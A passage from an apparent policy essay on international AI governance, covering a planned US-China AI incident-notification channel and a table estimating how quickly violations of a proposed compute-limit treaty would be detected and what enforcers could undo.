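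Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the two countries to agree to notify each other of accidents, not to set up comprehensive governance. One of them, Paul Triolo, pointed out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. Another, Chris McGuire, thought the summit's limited results might already be close to the most that US-China relations allow.

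On 11 November the Russian state outlet Sputnik quoted the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that the dialogue had begun (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). The countries were setting up the incident channel, and he expected them to exchange advice on testing advanced models before release. None of these accounts mentions a register of chips, inspections or a limit on training. The channel could help if one country's agents accidentally broke into the other's hospitals, but a government secretly training a model would have no reason to use the channel.

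### How soon a violation would come to light

Even if governments built the system in the MIRI draft, they would discover some violations much later than others. These judgements are rough and assume that the law prohibits each activity, though the draft often doesn't.

| Activity | When others would probably notice | What they could still undo |
|---|---|---|
| Training far above the limit | During construction or early in the run | Nearly everything, if they stop it in time |
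| Training slightly above it, or in many small clusters | During the run or after it | The run, or the finished model if nobody has copied it |
| Distillation through an interface | Within days or months, often after enough samples have left | Future access, but not the copied text |
| Post-training of open weights | When somebody publishes or sells the result | Very little after publication |
| A better scaffold | When its results attract attention | Access to the model, if the weights are closed |
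| A combination of narrow systems | When it does something its parts couldn't | Connections between services, if their owners cooperate |
| Research on cheaper training | When somebody talks, publishes or submits code | Funding and further work, but not the idea |

Authorities could detect a training run early because the chips have to be in place before the run produces any new capability. With the other activities, they would usually learn about the capability first and then look for its source. By then, the important part would be a file or an idea, which is easy to copy, and they couldn't prove that no copies remained.

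Enforcers could still restrict how widely people use a copied model or a new scaffold. Both need chips to run, and anyone serving millions of customers would need a registered data centre, where inspectors could order the system shut down. An unregistered cluster is more of a problem. Sixteen H100s running a 91-billion-parameter model could in theory generate 87,000 tokens a second, enough for about 1,700 copies each writing 50 tokens a second. The real number would be lower, but even a few hundred copies working around the clock could be enough for a small group to continue forbidden research.
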